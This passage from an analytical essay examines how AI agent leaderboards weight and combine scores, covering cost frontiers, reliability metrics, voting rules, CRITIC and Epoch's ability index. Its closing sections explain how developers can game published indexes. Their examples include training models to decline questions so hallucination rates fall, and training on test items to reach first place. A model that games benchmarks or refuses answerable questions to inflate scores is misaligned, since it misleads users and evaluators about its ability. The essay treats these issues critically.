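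The frontier is useful for ruling systems out. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, Princeton's *Claude Code* page lists Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at 77.78% accuracy for $87.16. Princeton's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists the same model running in another agent, CORE-Agent, at 42.22% for $168.99. The Claude Code configuration solved nearly twice as many tasks at about half the cost, so no buyer should prefer the other one, whatever their λ. The gap between two configurations of the same model is also a good reason to rank agent configurations rather than models.

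HAL draws its frontier as a convex hull, the outer boundary of the points with straight lines between them. Kapoor and colleagues justify the lines by noting that a buyer can split tasks at random between agents, for example by sending 30% to one and 70% to another. They also include the point at zero accuracy and zero cost, because a buyer can choose not to use an agent.

Splitting tasks between two systems can beat a third system that no single rival dominates. Claude Fable 5 led the June index with 60 points at $3.25 per task, though it was unavailable at the time. Sending 35% of tasks to Fable and 65% to GPT-5.5 would have cost $1.78 per task, the same as Opus, and scored about 56.75 against Opus's 56. With Fable available, Opus would also never rank first in the formula with λ, even though it would be on the Pareto frontier. Fable and GPT-5.5 tie when λ is 2.2 points per dollar, and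 at every λ one of them beats Opus. Opus might still suit someone who can't run two systems, or who has a hard limit of $2 per task and no way to split the work.

The frontier doesn't rank the remaining systems. It doesn't show whether one more point is worth $0.79, and it treats a one-point lead that is probably luck the same as a twenty-point lead. The frontier also depends on how one measures cost. Kapoor and colleagues found that curves based on tokens looked very different from curves based on dollars, which makes sense because developers charge very different prices per token. Adding measures makes the frontier less useful, since each one gives every agent another chance to be best at something.

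*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, also plots performance against cost instead of merging them. But its performance score is still a weighted combination of success and efficiency, because agents get less credit for solving a level in more actions than people need.

### Reliability is itself a composite

Reliability is harder to measure than cost, and the most developed attempt at measuring it needs a composite score of its own. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define twelve metrics in four groups, borrowing the groups from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. The overall score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Working through their formulas gives each metric's weight:

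| Group | Metric | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way | 11.1% |
| | Action mix | Whether attempts use similar types of action | 5.6% |
| | Action order | Whether the actions come in a similar order | 5.6% |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and calls stay steady | 11.1% |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close the agent's stated confidence is to the result | 33.3% |
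| | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success | 0% |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures | 0% |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 11.1% |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats and names change | 11.1% |
| | Prompts | Accuracy kept when the instructions have new wording | 11.1% |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rules | 0% |
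| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur | 0% |

Calibration and discrimination have no weight of their own because the Brier score reflects both. The Brier score therefore counts three times as much as whether an agent gives the same outcome twice.

Several of these metrics give high scores for behaviour that a buyer wouldn't value. Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, so a task scores 1 whether the agent always solves it or always fails it. (An earlier version of the formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, and the team corrected it after readers spotted the mistake.) Robustness is accuracy under disturbance divided by the agent's normal accuracy, so a weak agent gets full marks if disturbance doesn't make it worse.

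The tests use 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The figures below come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, and its pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Agent | Benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability |
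|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
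| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Claude 3 Haiku, which fails four tasks in five, has the highest robustness in the table. GPT-5.2 is more consistent than Gemini 3.5 Flash, although its success rate is 20 points lower. GPT-5.5 ranks second of 15 agents for reliability on τ-bench but eighth on GAIA, mostly because its consistency drops from 0.84 to 0.61.

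In the full GAIA table on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, an agent with 25.7% accuracy ties with Gemini 3.1 Pro on reliability at 0.82, although Gemini answers three times as many questions correctly. Of the 105 pairs of agents, 25 are ranked in opposite orders by accuracy and reliability, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.52. The two rankings are closer in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages over both benchmarks, with 15 reversed pairs and a tau of 0.71. The most accurate agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash at 80.0%, is third on reliability, and the most reliable agent is fourth on accuracy, at 74.6%.

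Some of this agreement comes from the formula. Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but an agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. On τ-bench, where they found severe overconfidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro has 82.1% accuracy and 0.83 predictability, and Gemini 2.5 Flash has 59.0% and 0.60. Predictability also varies far more between agents than the other two groups. It accounts for about 70% of the variance in the overall score when the effective-weight formula from earlier is applied to the tracker's 15 agents, although its stated weight is 33%.

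An equally weighted average of accuracy and reliability would rank agents mostly by accuracy, because accuracy varies more. Its standard deviation across the 15 agents is about 20 points, compared with about 5.5 for reliability. The most reliable agent would come fourth, the same as its rank on accuracy alone.

Rabanser and colleagues score safety separately and treat it as a hard constraint because averaging hides rare disasters. If an agent behaves safely in 99% of tasks and causes the worst grade of harm in the other 1%, its safety score is 0.99. If safety were a fourth equal component, this agent's composite would be only 0.0025 lower than that of an otherwise identical but perfectly safe agent. The safety score is itself an average, though, with severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so one catastrophic violation counts the same as four minor ones.

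A hard constraint also needs a cutoff, and small samples make cutoffs unreliable. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 has a safety score of 0.968, and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists 0.962 for GPT-5.5. A minimum of 0.965 would exclude GPT-5.5, the more reliable agent, and keep GPT-5.2. The published percentages fit 78 attempts per agent, with five violations by GPT-5.5 and four by GPT-5.2, a difference of one attempt. A language model judged the violations, which is another source of error.

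### One number or several

The best argument for a single number is that buyers have to choose. Anyone who picked GPT-5.5 over Opus at June's prices acted as if each dollar saved was worth at least 1.3 index points, or less if rounding made Opus look better than it was. Writing down this exchange rate, λ, lets colleagues dispute it and apply it to the next forty models. Without it, people compare charts by eye and may value a dollar differently each time.

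The argument against a fixed λ is that no single value suits everyone. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that assist a person who checks their work from agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. The formula represents this difference with *F*, the damage from a failure, which a benchmark can't observe.

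The value of predictability varies in the same way. Suppose agent A solves 90 tasks in 100 and gives no warning about the other ten. Agent B solves 80, but passes 15 of its 20 failures to a person before doing any damage. A leaves ten unnoticed failures, while B leaves five and requires 15 handovers. B is cheaper if an unnoticed failure costs more than three times as much as a handover. That is likely for refunds and unlikely for drafting emails, so the agents' ranking should depend on the job.

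A cost-adjusted ranking also goes out of date whenever a developer changes its prices. If Anthropic had halved the price of Opus 4.8 in June, Opus would have cost $0.89 per task, less than GPT-5.5, and would have dominated that model. A ranking that included cost in the composite score would have changed even though neither model had changed, and readers who saw only that score couldn't have told a price cut from an improvement in the model.

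Huang advises leaderboards to report cost, latency and repeated attempts separately instead of silently combining them into one ranking, which is the better default for a public table. Buyers can then calculate a single score using their own prices. To do so, they need each agent configuration's published success, cost in dollars and time in minutes. For agents that work unsupervised, they also need the rate and severity of failures that nobody catches. Severity is the hardest to find, because most leaderboards record whether an agent failed but not what the failure would have cost.

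## Ranking without fixed weights

Some leaderboards rank agents without preset weights. They count wins, calculate weights from the scores, or estimate a single underlying ability from all the results. How much each benchmark counts still depends on less visible factors, such as which benchmarks are included or how widely the scores vary.

### Benchmarks as voters

A voting rule treats each benchmark as a voter that ranks the agents, and uses only those rankings. The most common one in AI is the mean win rate, which is the share of rivals an agent beats on each benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks. The Borda count, an old election rule, gives the last agent on a benchmark zero points, the next one up one point, and so on, then adds up each agent's points across benchmarks. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) note in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that the two rules produce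 the same order when no agents tie, since each Borda point stands for one beaten rival. MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into numbers for search, uses the Borda count. A third rule, pairwise majority, compares two agents at a time and puts the one that wins on more benchmarks ahead.

These rules need no normalisation. Artificial Analysis wouldn't have to decide how to convert an Elo rating, and a test with widely spread scores couldn't outweigh the others. But the rules don't account for the size of a lead. In the first section's invented example, agent B beats agent A on research and office work but loses on coding, so B wins by two benchmarks to one. If A's coding score rose from 0.70 to 1.00, an equally weighted average would put A first, while the majority rule would still pick B.

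Voting also counts a near-tie as a full win. The median gap between neighbouring top entries on SWE-bench Verified was one task, so luck would decide many of that benchmark's votes.

### How a fourth agent reverses two others

Under mean win rate, the order of two agents can depend on who else is on the list. Suppose five benchmarks rank three agents, P, Q and R, and then a fourth agent, S, joins:

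| | Three agents | After S joins |
|---|---|---|
| Order on benchmarks 1, 2 and 3 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| Order on benchmarks 4 and 5 | Q, P, R | Q, S, P, R |
| P's mean win rate | 80% | 73% |
| Q's mean win rate | 70% | 80% |

With three agents and five benchmarks, each agent has ten contests, five against each rival. P wins eight and Q wins seven, so P ranks first. Adding a fourth agent, S, gives P and Q five more contests each. Q wins all five and P wins three, which puts Q first with 12 wins to P's 11. The order changes even though P and Q have the same results as before and nobody would choose S over Q, since S is worse on every benchmark.

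Zhang and Hardt (2024) give a similar example in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, with nine tasks and a fourth model that breaks a tie between two others. (They print 17/36 for one of the new win rates, but their rankings give 16/36. The order is the same either way.)

Both examples illustrate a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 about elections. Zhang and Hardt restate it for benchmarks. With at least three models and three tasks, no rule that uses only each task's ranking can meet all of these conditions:

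1. The rule gives an overall ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.
2. If every task puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
3. The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
4. No single task dictates the overall order.

Mean win rate and the Borda count fail the third condition, as the example of P and Q shows. Pairwise majority meets it, since P beats Q by three benchmarks to two whether or not S is included. But pairwise majority fails the first condition. In Zhang and Hardt's nine tasks, the first model beats the second on six, the second beats the third on seven, and the third beats the first on five. Each of the three loses to another, so the rule produces no winner.

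Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rules that use the scores themselves. A weighted average with a fixed normalisation always orders P and Q the same way, whoever else enters. But it has to fix how many points on one benchmark make up for a point on another, which is the judgement that voting rules were meant to avoid. The theorem also shows only that every voting rule fails on some set of results, not how often real benchmarks produce such results.

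### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt tested this on 18 existing benchmarks for language and image models, none of them for agents. Seven rank by average scores and eleven by wins. They measured two things:

- Diversity is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. It is 0 if every task gives the same ranking and 1 if the rankings are unrelated.
- Sensitivity is how far the overall ranking can move, at worst, after a change that shouldn't matter. For benchmarks that rank by wins, an example is adding weaker models to the list. For those that average scores, it is replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones.

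More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to the choice of weights. A benchmark that copied one task many times would have a perfectly stable ranking, but it would measure only one thing.

If a benchmark averages its tests and a fifth of one test's answer key is random, every gap between models on that test shrinks by about a fifth, which has the same effect on the ranking as cutting the test's weight by a fifth. So Zhang and Hardt were in effect reweighting the tasks, and they found, as Foster and colleagues did for country rankings, that a ranking is fragile when its components disagree. Their sensitivity figures are worst cases found by an algorithm, so a typical change would move the ranking less.

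HELM, Stanford's collection of language-model benchmarks, ranked models by mean win rate for years and was the best-known leaderboard to do so. Its 2025 leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, ranks by mean score instead. Under mean win rate, a model's win rate changes whenever the leaderboard adds a rival, and a narrow win counts as much as a large one. A mean score has neither problem, as long as the components share a sensible scale. But mean win rate is harder to game than an average, according to Gordienko and colleagues.

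### One vote each is a weighting

Giving every benchmark one vote is still a choice of weights, because it counts each benchmark on somebody's list equally. P beats Q by three benchmarks to two, but if the owners of benchmarks 4 and 5 each split their test into two halves with the same results, Q wins by four to three. With one vote each, the tests on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard would give six of 20 votes to a single skill, calling several functions.

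Votes can also be unequal, as in the OECD handbook's pairwise rule, but the leaderboard's owner then has to choose weights again. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the invented agents A and B each get half of the votes and tie.

### Giving each agent its best weights

Another approach, known as "benefit of the doubt", scores each entrant using the weights that favor it most. It comes from data envelopment analysis, a method for comparing the efficiency of firms when nobody knows the right prices. *Creating composite indicators with DEA and robustness analysis* (Cherchye, Moesen, Saisana, Saltelli, Tarantola and colleagues, 2006) applies it to the Technology Achievement Index. Part of its appeal is political, because no country can complain that the weights were unfair to it.

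For agent *a*, a computer searches all non-negative weights for the ones that maximise

(*a*'s weighted score) / (the best weighted score that any agent gets with the same weights).

The maximum is the agent's final score, and it can't exceed 1. Add a third invented agent to the two from the first section:

| | Coding | Research | Office work | Benefit-of-the-doubt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
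| Agent B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Agent C | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

A gets 1.00 with all the weight on coding, and B gets 1.00 with all the weight on research. C does best with half the weight on each. It then scores 0.525 while A and B both score 0.55, so C gets 0.525 / 0.55, or about 0.95.

C is better than A at research and better than B at coding, so neither dominates it, but no weights put C first. Claude Opus 4.8 was in the same position in the cost comparison once buyers could split their tasks between Fable and GPT-5.5. Benefit of the doubt is therefore a good way to narrow a long list to the agents that could be somebody's best choice. Measuring a component in different units doesn't change the result, because the weights adjust to cancel the change.

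This method is much worse at picking a winner, because any agent with the top score on a single component gets 1.00. All six models that led an evaluation in the October Intelligence Index would tie for first. Each agent's score also uses different weights, so a reader can't use the scores to work out why one agent ranks above another.

Cherchye and colleagues deal with the extreme weights by limiting the share of an agent's total that each component may supply. If every component in the example must supply between 20% and 50%, B still scores 1.00 but A falls to 0.98, because coding can no longer supply all of A's total. These limits are a looser form of weights. Cherchye and colleagues took theirs from a panel of 21 experts, no two of whom proposed the same weights. None of them chose equal weights, which the United Nations uses for the index.

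### CRITIC: weights from spread and overlap

CRITIC, a method from operations research, calculates one set of weights for everybody from the scores. A component gets more weight if entrants differ widely on it and if it doesn't repeat what the other components measure:

1. Rescale every component so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1.
2. Calculate each component's standard deviation, σ.
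3. For each component, subtract its correlation with every other component from 1, and add up the results.
4. Multiply the sum by σ, then scale the products so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose three tests have the same standard deviation, the first two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is uncorrelated with both. The sums in step 3 are 1.1, 1.1 and 2, so the weights are 26%, 26% and 48%. Equal weights would give the two correlated tests 67% of the total, while CRITIC gives them 52%.

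That is a sensible correction for counting one ability twice, but the formula doesn't distinguish a test of a different ability from one that measures nothing. If the third test's scores were random numbers, they would be unrelated to the others, and the test would get the same 48%. The weights also depend on which agents are on the list, because a new entrant changes the spreads and the correlations.

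*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses CRITIC to rank AI benchmarks rather than agents. It scores 158 benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave, and how widely developers of capable models report them. CRITIC gave these three components weights of 32.6%, 35.7% and 31.6%.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether CRITIC makes the ranking more stable than equal weights do. They added random noise to the models' scores, recalculated everything and compared the new ranking with the original. They also removed some of the models at random and did the same. These are rank correlations, where 1 means an unchanged order:

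| Test | CRITIC | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Noise of 0.10 | 0.918 | 0.911 |
| Noise of 0.20 | 0.858 | 0.843 |
| 5% of models removed | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| 30% of models removed | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| 60% of models removed | 0.926 | 0.930 |

CRITIC has a small advantage over equal weights under noise. Zhu and colleagues say it was also consistently more stable when models were missing, but their figures show no real difference, and equal weights did slightly better when they removed 30% or more of the models.

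Neither result is surprising, because the CRITIC weights differ from equal weights by only 2.4 percentage points. The choice of components mattered far more, since dropping any one of the three moved the average benchmark by 11 to 16 places. A stable ranking also isn't necessarily a good one, since an alphabetical list would pass both tests perfectly.

### Estimating one ability

Most AI models have scores on only some benchmarks, and every rule so far handles these gaps poorly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, deals with them using item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presented the original version, which used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index now uses 41 benchmarks.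 It ranks language models, though some of its benchmarks are agent tasks.

The index assumes that each model has one ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4:

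| Model's ability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A benchmark gets a steep slope if its questions are all about equally hard. It then separates models well near that level of difficulty and poorly elsewhere, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains. A benchmark with a wider range of difficulty covers more levels, with fewer questions at each.

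Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### What replaces the weights

No one sets a weight for each benchmark, but benchmarks still have unequal influence. Suppose a model scores 59% on WeirdML, which suggests an ability of 150, and 24% on ARC-AGI, which suggests 140. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, the estimate comes out at about 141.5, much closer to the ARC-AGI figure. From Epoch AI's formulas, a benchmark's pull on a model's estimate is roughly proportional to

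α²p(1 − p) / σ²,

where *p* is the model's expected score and σ is how noisy the benchmark's results are. The slope counts twice over, so ARC-AGI pulls about six times as hard as WeirdML here.

The p(1 − p) part makes a benchmark's influence depend on the model as well. It is 0.25 when a model scores 50% and 0.05 when it scores 95%, so a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved has little effect on their order but still helps to rank weaker ones. This is useful because a fixed weight would keep counting differences between the best models that are mostly noise. The drawback is that a benchmark's influence varies from row to row, and a reader can't check a model's total with simple arithmetic.

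The choice of benchmarks also acts as a weighting. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and leaves out those with Elo ratings. Its *Domain-specific ECI* shows how much this choice matters by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope and re-estimating the models' abilities from only the software or only the mathematics benchmarks. The order of the models can reverse. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164 overall, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software alone.

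Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is excellent in its own field.

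A statistical model that gives each AI model several abilities would fit better but needs more data than exists. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses four abilities, which the researchers labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic capabilities and older question-answering. It predicted left-out scores much better than the one-ability version did. But only 6% of its table had data, and repeated runs settled on different answers until the researchers added assumptions, such as that new releases usually improve on old ones. Even without those problems, someone would have to weight the four abilities to rank the models.

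### How sure the index is

Epoch AI reports each ability with a 90% credible interval, the range that holds the middle 90% of the probability under the fitted model. These intervals are wide compared with the gaps at the top. In one Epoch AI table, GPT-5.5 Pro leads Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, with intervals of roughly 158 to 170 and 158 to 169. In another, Fable leads by 162.5 to 161.7. The order may have changed because of new data or a new method, and neither order means much.

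Overlapping intervals don't prove that two agents are tied. Suppose one agent scores 60 and another 63.5, each with a margin of error of 2 points. Their intervals, 58 to 62 and 61.5 to 65.5, overlap. But the gap is 3.5 points, and the margin of error for the difference between two independent scores is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, so the second agent does look better. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives direct comparison of models as one reason for the current method. That method produces many sets of plausible abilities, each covering every model, so one can count how often one model is ahead of another.

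The index also shares a weakness with mean win rate, in that a model's value may shift slightly even when its own scores haven't changed, because everything is fitted together. Fable 5.1 had 164 when Lee compared it with Astra, but 166 in the October newsletter by Mantell and Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*, though new scores for Fable itself may explain some of the increase.

A single ability score can also hide disagreement between users. LMArena shows people two chatbot replies, asks which is better, and fits one quality score per model to the votes. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues show the problem in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*. Suppose 60% of users rank six models from *a* down to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The fitted ranking is *a* to *f*, so the top three are the models the minority likes least. A different population, in which everybody's favourite is *a*, *b*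 or *c*, can produce the same pairwise results and the same ranking, so the pairwise votes can't show which population is real.

### Tiers and ranges

Leaderboards can also publish less precise rankings, such as rank intervals or tiers that group agents the data can't separate. LMArena, for example, displays ties when intervals overlap.

Tiers are easier to read, but their boundaries are hard to place. Suppose three agents score 60, 58 and 56, and only gaps of 3 points or more are reliable. The first two are tied, and so are the last two, but the first is reliably better than the third. Putting all three in one tier hides that difference. If the top tier holds only the agents tied with the leader, the third agent falls into a lower tier than the second even though the gap between them isn't reliable, and its developer could fairly object.

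Most tiers account for noise in the scores but treat the weights as fixed. A leaderboard could also account for disagreement about the weights by placing one agent above another only if it scores higher under every weighting within agreed limits. In StoreBench, for example, Gemini beats GPT-5.6 Sol whenever business gets at least two thirds of the weight. On an index of very different evaluations, this rule could leave most of the leading models unranked relative to each other.

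### Leaving the weights to the reader

A leaderboard can let readers set the weights themselves. Epoch AI planned a simple version of this, in which readers would choose their own subset of benchmarks. This approach suits buyers who know what they will use the agent for, and nobody else has to agree with their weights.

A leaderboard that lets readers adjust the weights still has to open with default weights, and readers who never change them will see the publisher's ranking. Marketing departments will find the weights that put their product first, and a claim to be "number one" will mean little unless it states the weights.

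Publishing only the component scores avoids even that default. This is the most honest option but also the least convenient, because forty models on nine evaluations make 360 numbers. A reader in a hurry will look at a favourite column or average the columns by eye, which amounts to choosing weights without noticing. Somebody else will probably publish the average even if the leaderboard does not.

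Demand for a single number affects even groups that calculate more. Epoch AI puts an interval on each of its scores, but its November newsletter, by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), announced Claude Fable 5.2's record score of 174 without one. That is reasonable in a newsletter, and most readers wouldn't have wanted the interval.

If a leaderboard publishes one number and no scores are missing, a weighted average with public weights and components is usually the best choice. It is crude, but anyone can recalculate it and dispute the weights. An ability estimate is better when many scores are missing or when the aim is to track progress over years, because old and new models rarely share tests. Counting wins makes sense mainly when the components' scales aren't comparable.

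Any of these can keep its single number and still flag close calls. Next to each agent, the leaderboard could show whether that agent's lead over the one below is larger than the noise, and the smallest change in weights that would reverse their order. For the invented agents, the second note would be "B overtakes A if 5 points of weight move from coding to research."

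## How developers can game an index with published weights

A developer that wants to climb a weighted index has to decide where to spend its training budget. A dollar spent on component *i* raises the composite by

wᵢ × (points gained on component *i* per dollar),

so the next dollar should go where this product is largest. Developers can estimate the gain per dollar from their own training runs, and Artificial Analysis publishes the weights.

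On the Intelligence Index, FrontierCode has a weight of 15% and GDP.pdf has a weight of 5%, so one point on FrontierCode raises the index as much as three points on GDP.pdf. If a point costs $3 million on FrontierCode and $500,000 on GDP.pdf (both figures are invented), then spending $3 million on FrontierCode adds 0.15 points to the index, while spending it on GDP.pdf adds 0.30. The developer should therefore work on GDP.pdf first, despite its smaller weight.

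The published component scores also show where a model has room to improve. For three evaluations where Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed in October, Artificial Analysis gave both its score and the best one:

| Evaluation | Weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best score | Index points gained by matching the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 34% | 63% | 4.4 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 37% | 68% | 3.1 |
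| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 45% | 72% | 2.7 |

Kimi is further behind on HLE-Diamond than on Terminal-Bench-Science, but catching up on Terminal-Bench-Science is worth 40% more.

Gaming an index means raising a score without raising the ability that the score is supposed to measure. A developer that improves its agent at research workflows because they carry 15% of the index is not gaming it, since the agent has become better at research. Published weights help developers with both gaming and real improvement, because they show which scores count most toward the index.

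### How effort follows the weights

In practice, each further point usually takes more effort than the last, so a developer spreads its effort across tests instead of putting it all into one. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) work out how a developer would divide that effort. They adapt an economic model of an employer who rewards a worker for several measured tasks, with the benchmark's designer as the employer and the developer as the worker.

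In the simplest case, each kind of training improves only one test, and its cost rises with the square of the effort. The lab's best effort on test *i* is then

aᵢ = vᵢgᵢ / cᵢ,

where vᵢ is the test's weight, gᵢ is the number of points that a unit of effort adds, and cᵢ sets how fast the cost climbs. Tripling a weight triples the effort. How much society values the ability doesn't appear in the formula, so it affects the lab only through the weight that the designer chose.

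Haupt and colleagues then ask which weights the designer should choose. With a single test the answer is

v = xw / (x + rs),

where *w* is the value of the ability to society, *x* is how easily effort improves the score, *s* is how noisy the score is, and *r* is how much the lab dislikes risk. If the score has no noise, the best weight equals the value. If *rs* is as large as *x*, the best weight is half the value, because a noisy score makes the lab's investment a gamble and the model counts that risk as a cost. So even a designer who knows exactly what users value shouldn't always use those values as weights.

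They also used a small model to estimate the cost of improving on each question in a standard set of language-model tests. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, was the cheapest way to improve on about half of the questions. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, was cheapest for a third, and more pretraining on general text for 14%. They conclude that weighting every question equally would steer labs towards whatever fine-tuning can fix. These are single questions with one-word answers, so the shares may not apply to agents. However, the tests in an agent index also differ in how cheaply developers can raise their scores on them.

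### What declining to answer earns

A published formula can reward a change in behaviour as well as a gain in ability. AA-Omniscience, for example, contributes 10 index points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals, so a model can lower its rate by refusing questions it would otherwise get wrong.

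Here is what four invented models would earn on 100 questions:

| Behaviour | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Declines a few | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 6.0 |
| Declines exactly what it would get wrong | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0% | 10.0 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 5.0 |

A model that refuses every question scores the same as one that answers every question and gets half right. The model that declines a few questions could gain four points by also declining the 40 it gets wrong. To gain four points by learning facts, it would have to answer about 28 of those 40 correctly.

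Of course, a model can't know exactly which answers are wrong, so it has to decide how sure to be before answering. For the model that declines a few, answering one more question correctly adds about 0.02 points and answering it wrongly costs 0.10. Answering therefore pays only if the model is at least 83% sure. In general, the break-even confidence is

1 / (3 − 2c − h),

where *c* is the model's accuracy and *h* its hallucination rate. If the same model had a hallucination rate close to zero, the threshold would fall to 50%.

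When *h* is larger than 2(1 − c), the threshold passes 100%, and a model would lose points by correctly answering a question it had declined. The correct answer reduces the number of failures, so wrong answers make up a larger share of them. This happens at an accuracy of 60% and a hallucination rate of 92%, which was GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate in September. Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and always breaks even at 50% confidence, but the index doesn't use it.

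Real models differ a lot in how often they decline. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its models on SimpleQA, another test of factual knowledge. The last two columns apply the Intelligence Index's formula to the published figures:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | 5.5 |
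| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 2.5 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads by two percentage points. If accuracy and hallucination still shared a weight of 15%, giving hallucination less than half a percentage point of that weight would be enough to reverse the order.

The reward for declining to answer is deliberate. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages labs to train models that attempt every question. A developer that trains its model to recognise questions it can't answer correctly is responding as intended, and the model's users benefit. But a developer can earn the same points by training its model to decline more obscure trivia questions, which does little for anyone using it to write code.

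### Training on the test as bribery

The most direct way to game a benchmark is to train on its questions and answers. Gordienko and colleagues ask how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They treat the benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Training on a task's test data is like bribing a voter to move one candidate up the ballot while leaving the others in the same order, which election researchers call shift bribery.

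Finding the cheapest set of voters to bribe is NP-hard under the Borda count and mean win rate (the average share of rivals beaten), so no known method solves every case quickly. This gives little protection in practice, because Gordienko and colleagues could calculate the exact answer for thousands of models with standard software.

For a plain average, the calculation is easy. Let *m* be the number of tasks and Δ the gap between the target model's average and the leader's:

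1. For each task, work out the largest possible gain, G.
2. Sort the gains from largest to smallest.
3. Add them up until the total reaches m × Δ. The number of gains added is the number of tasks to train on.

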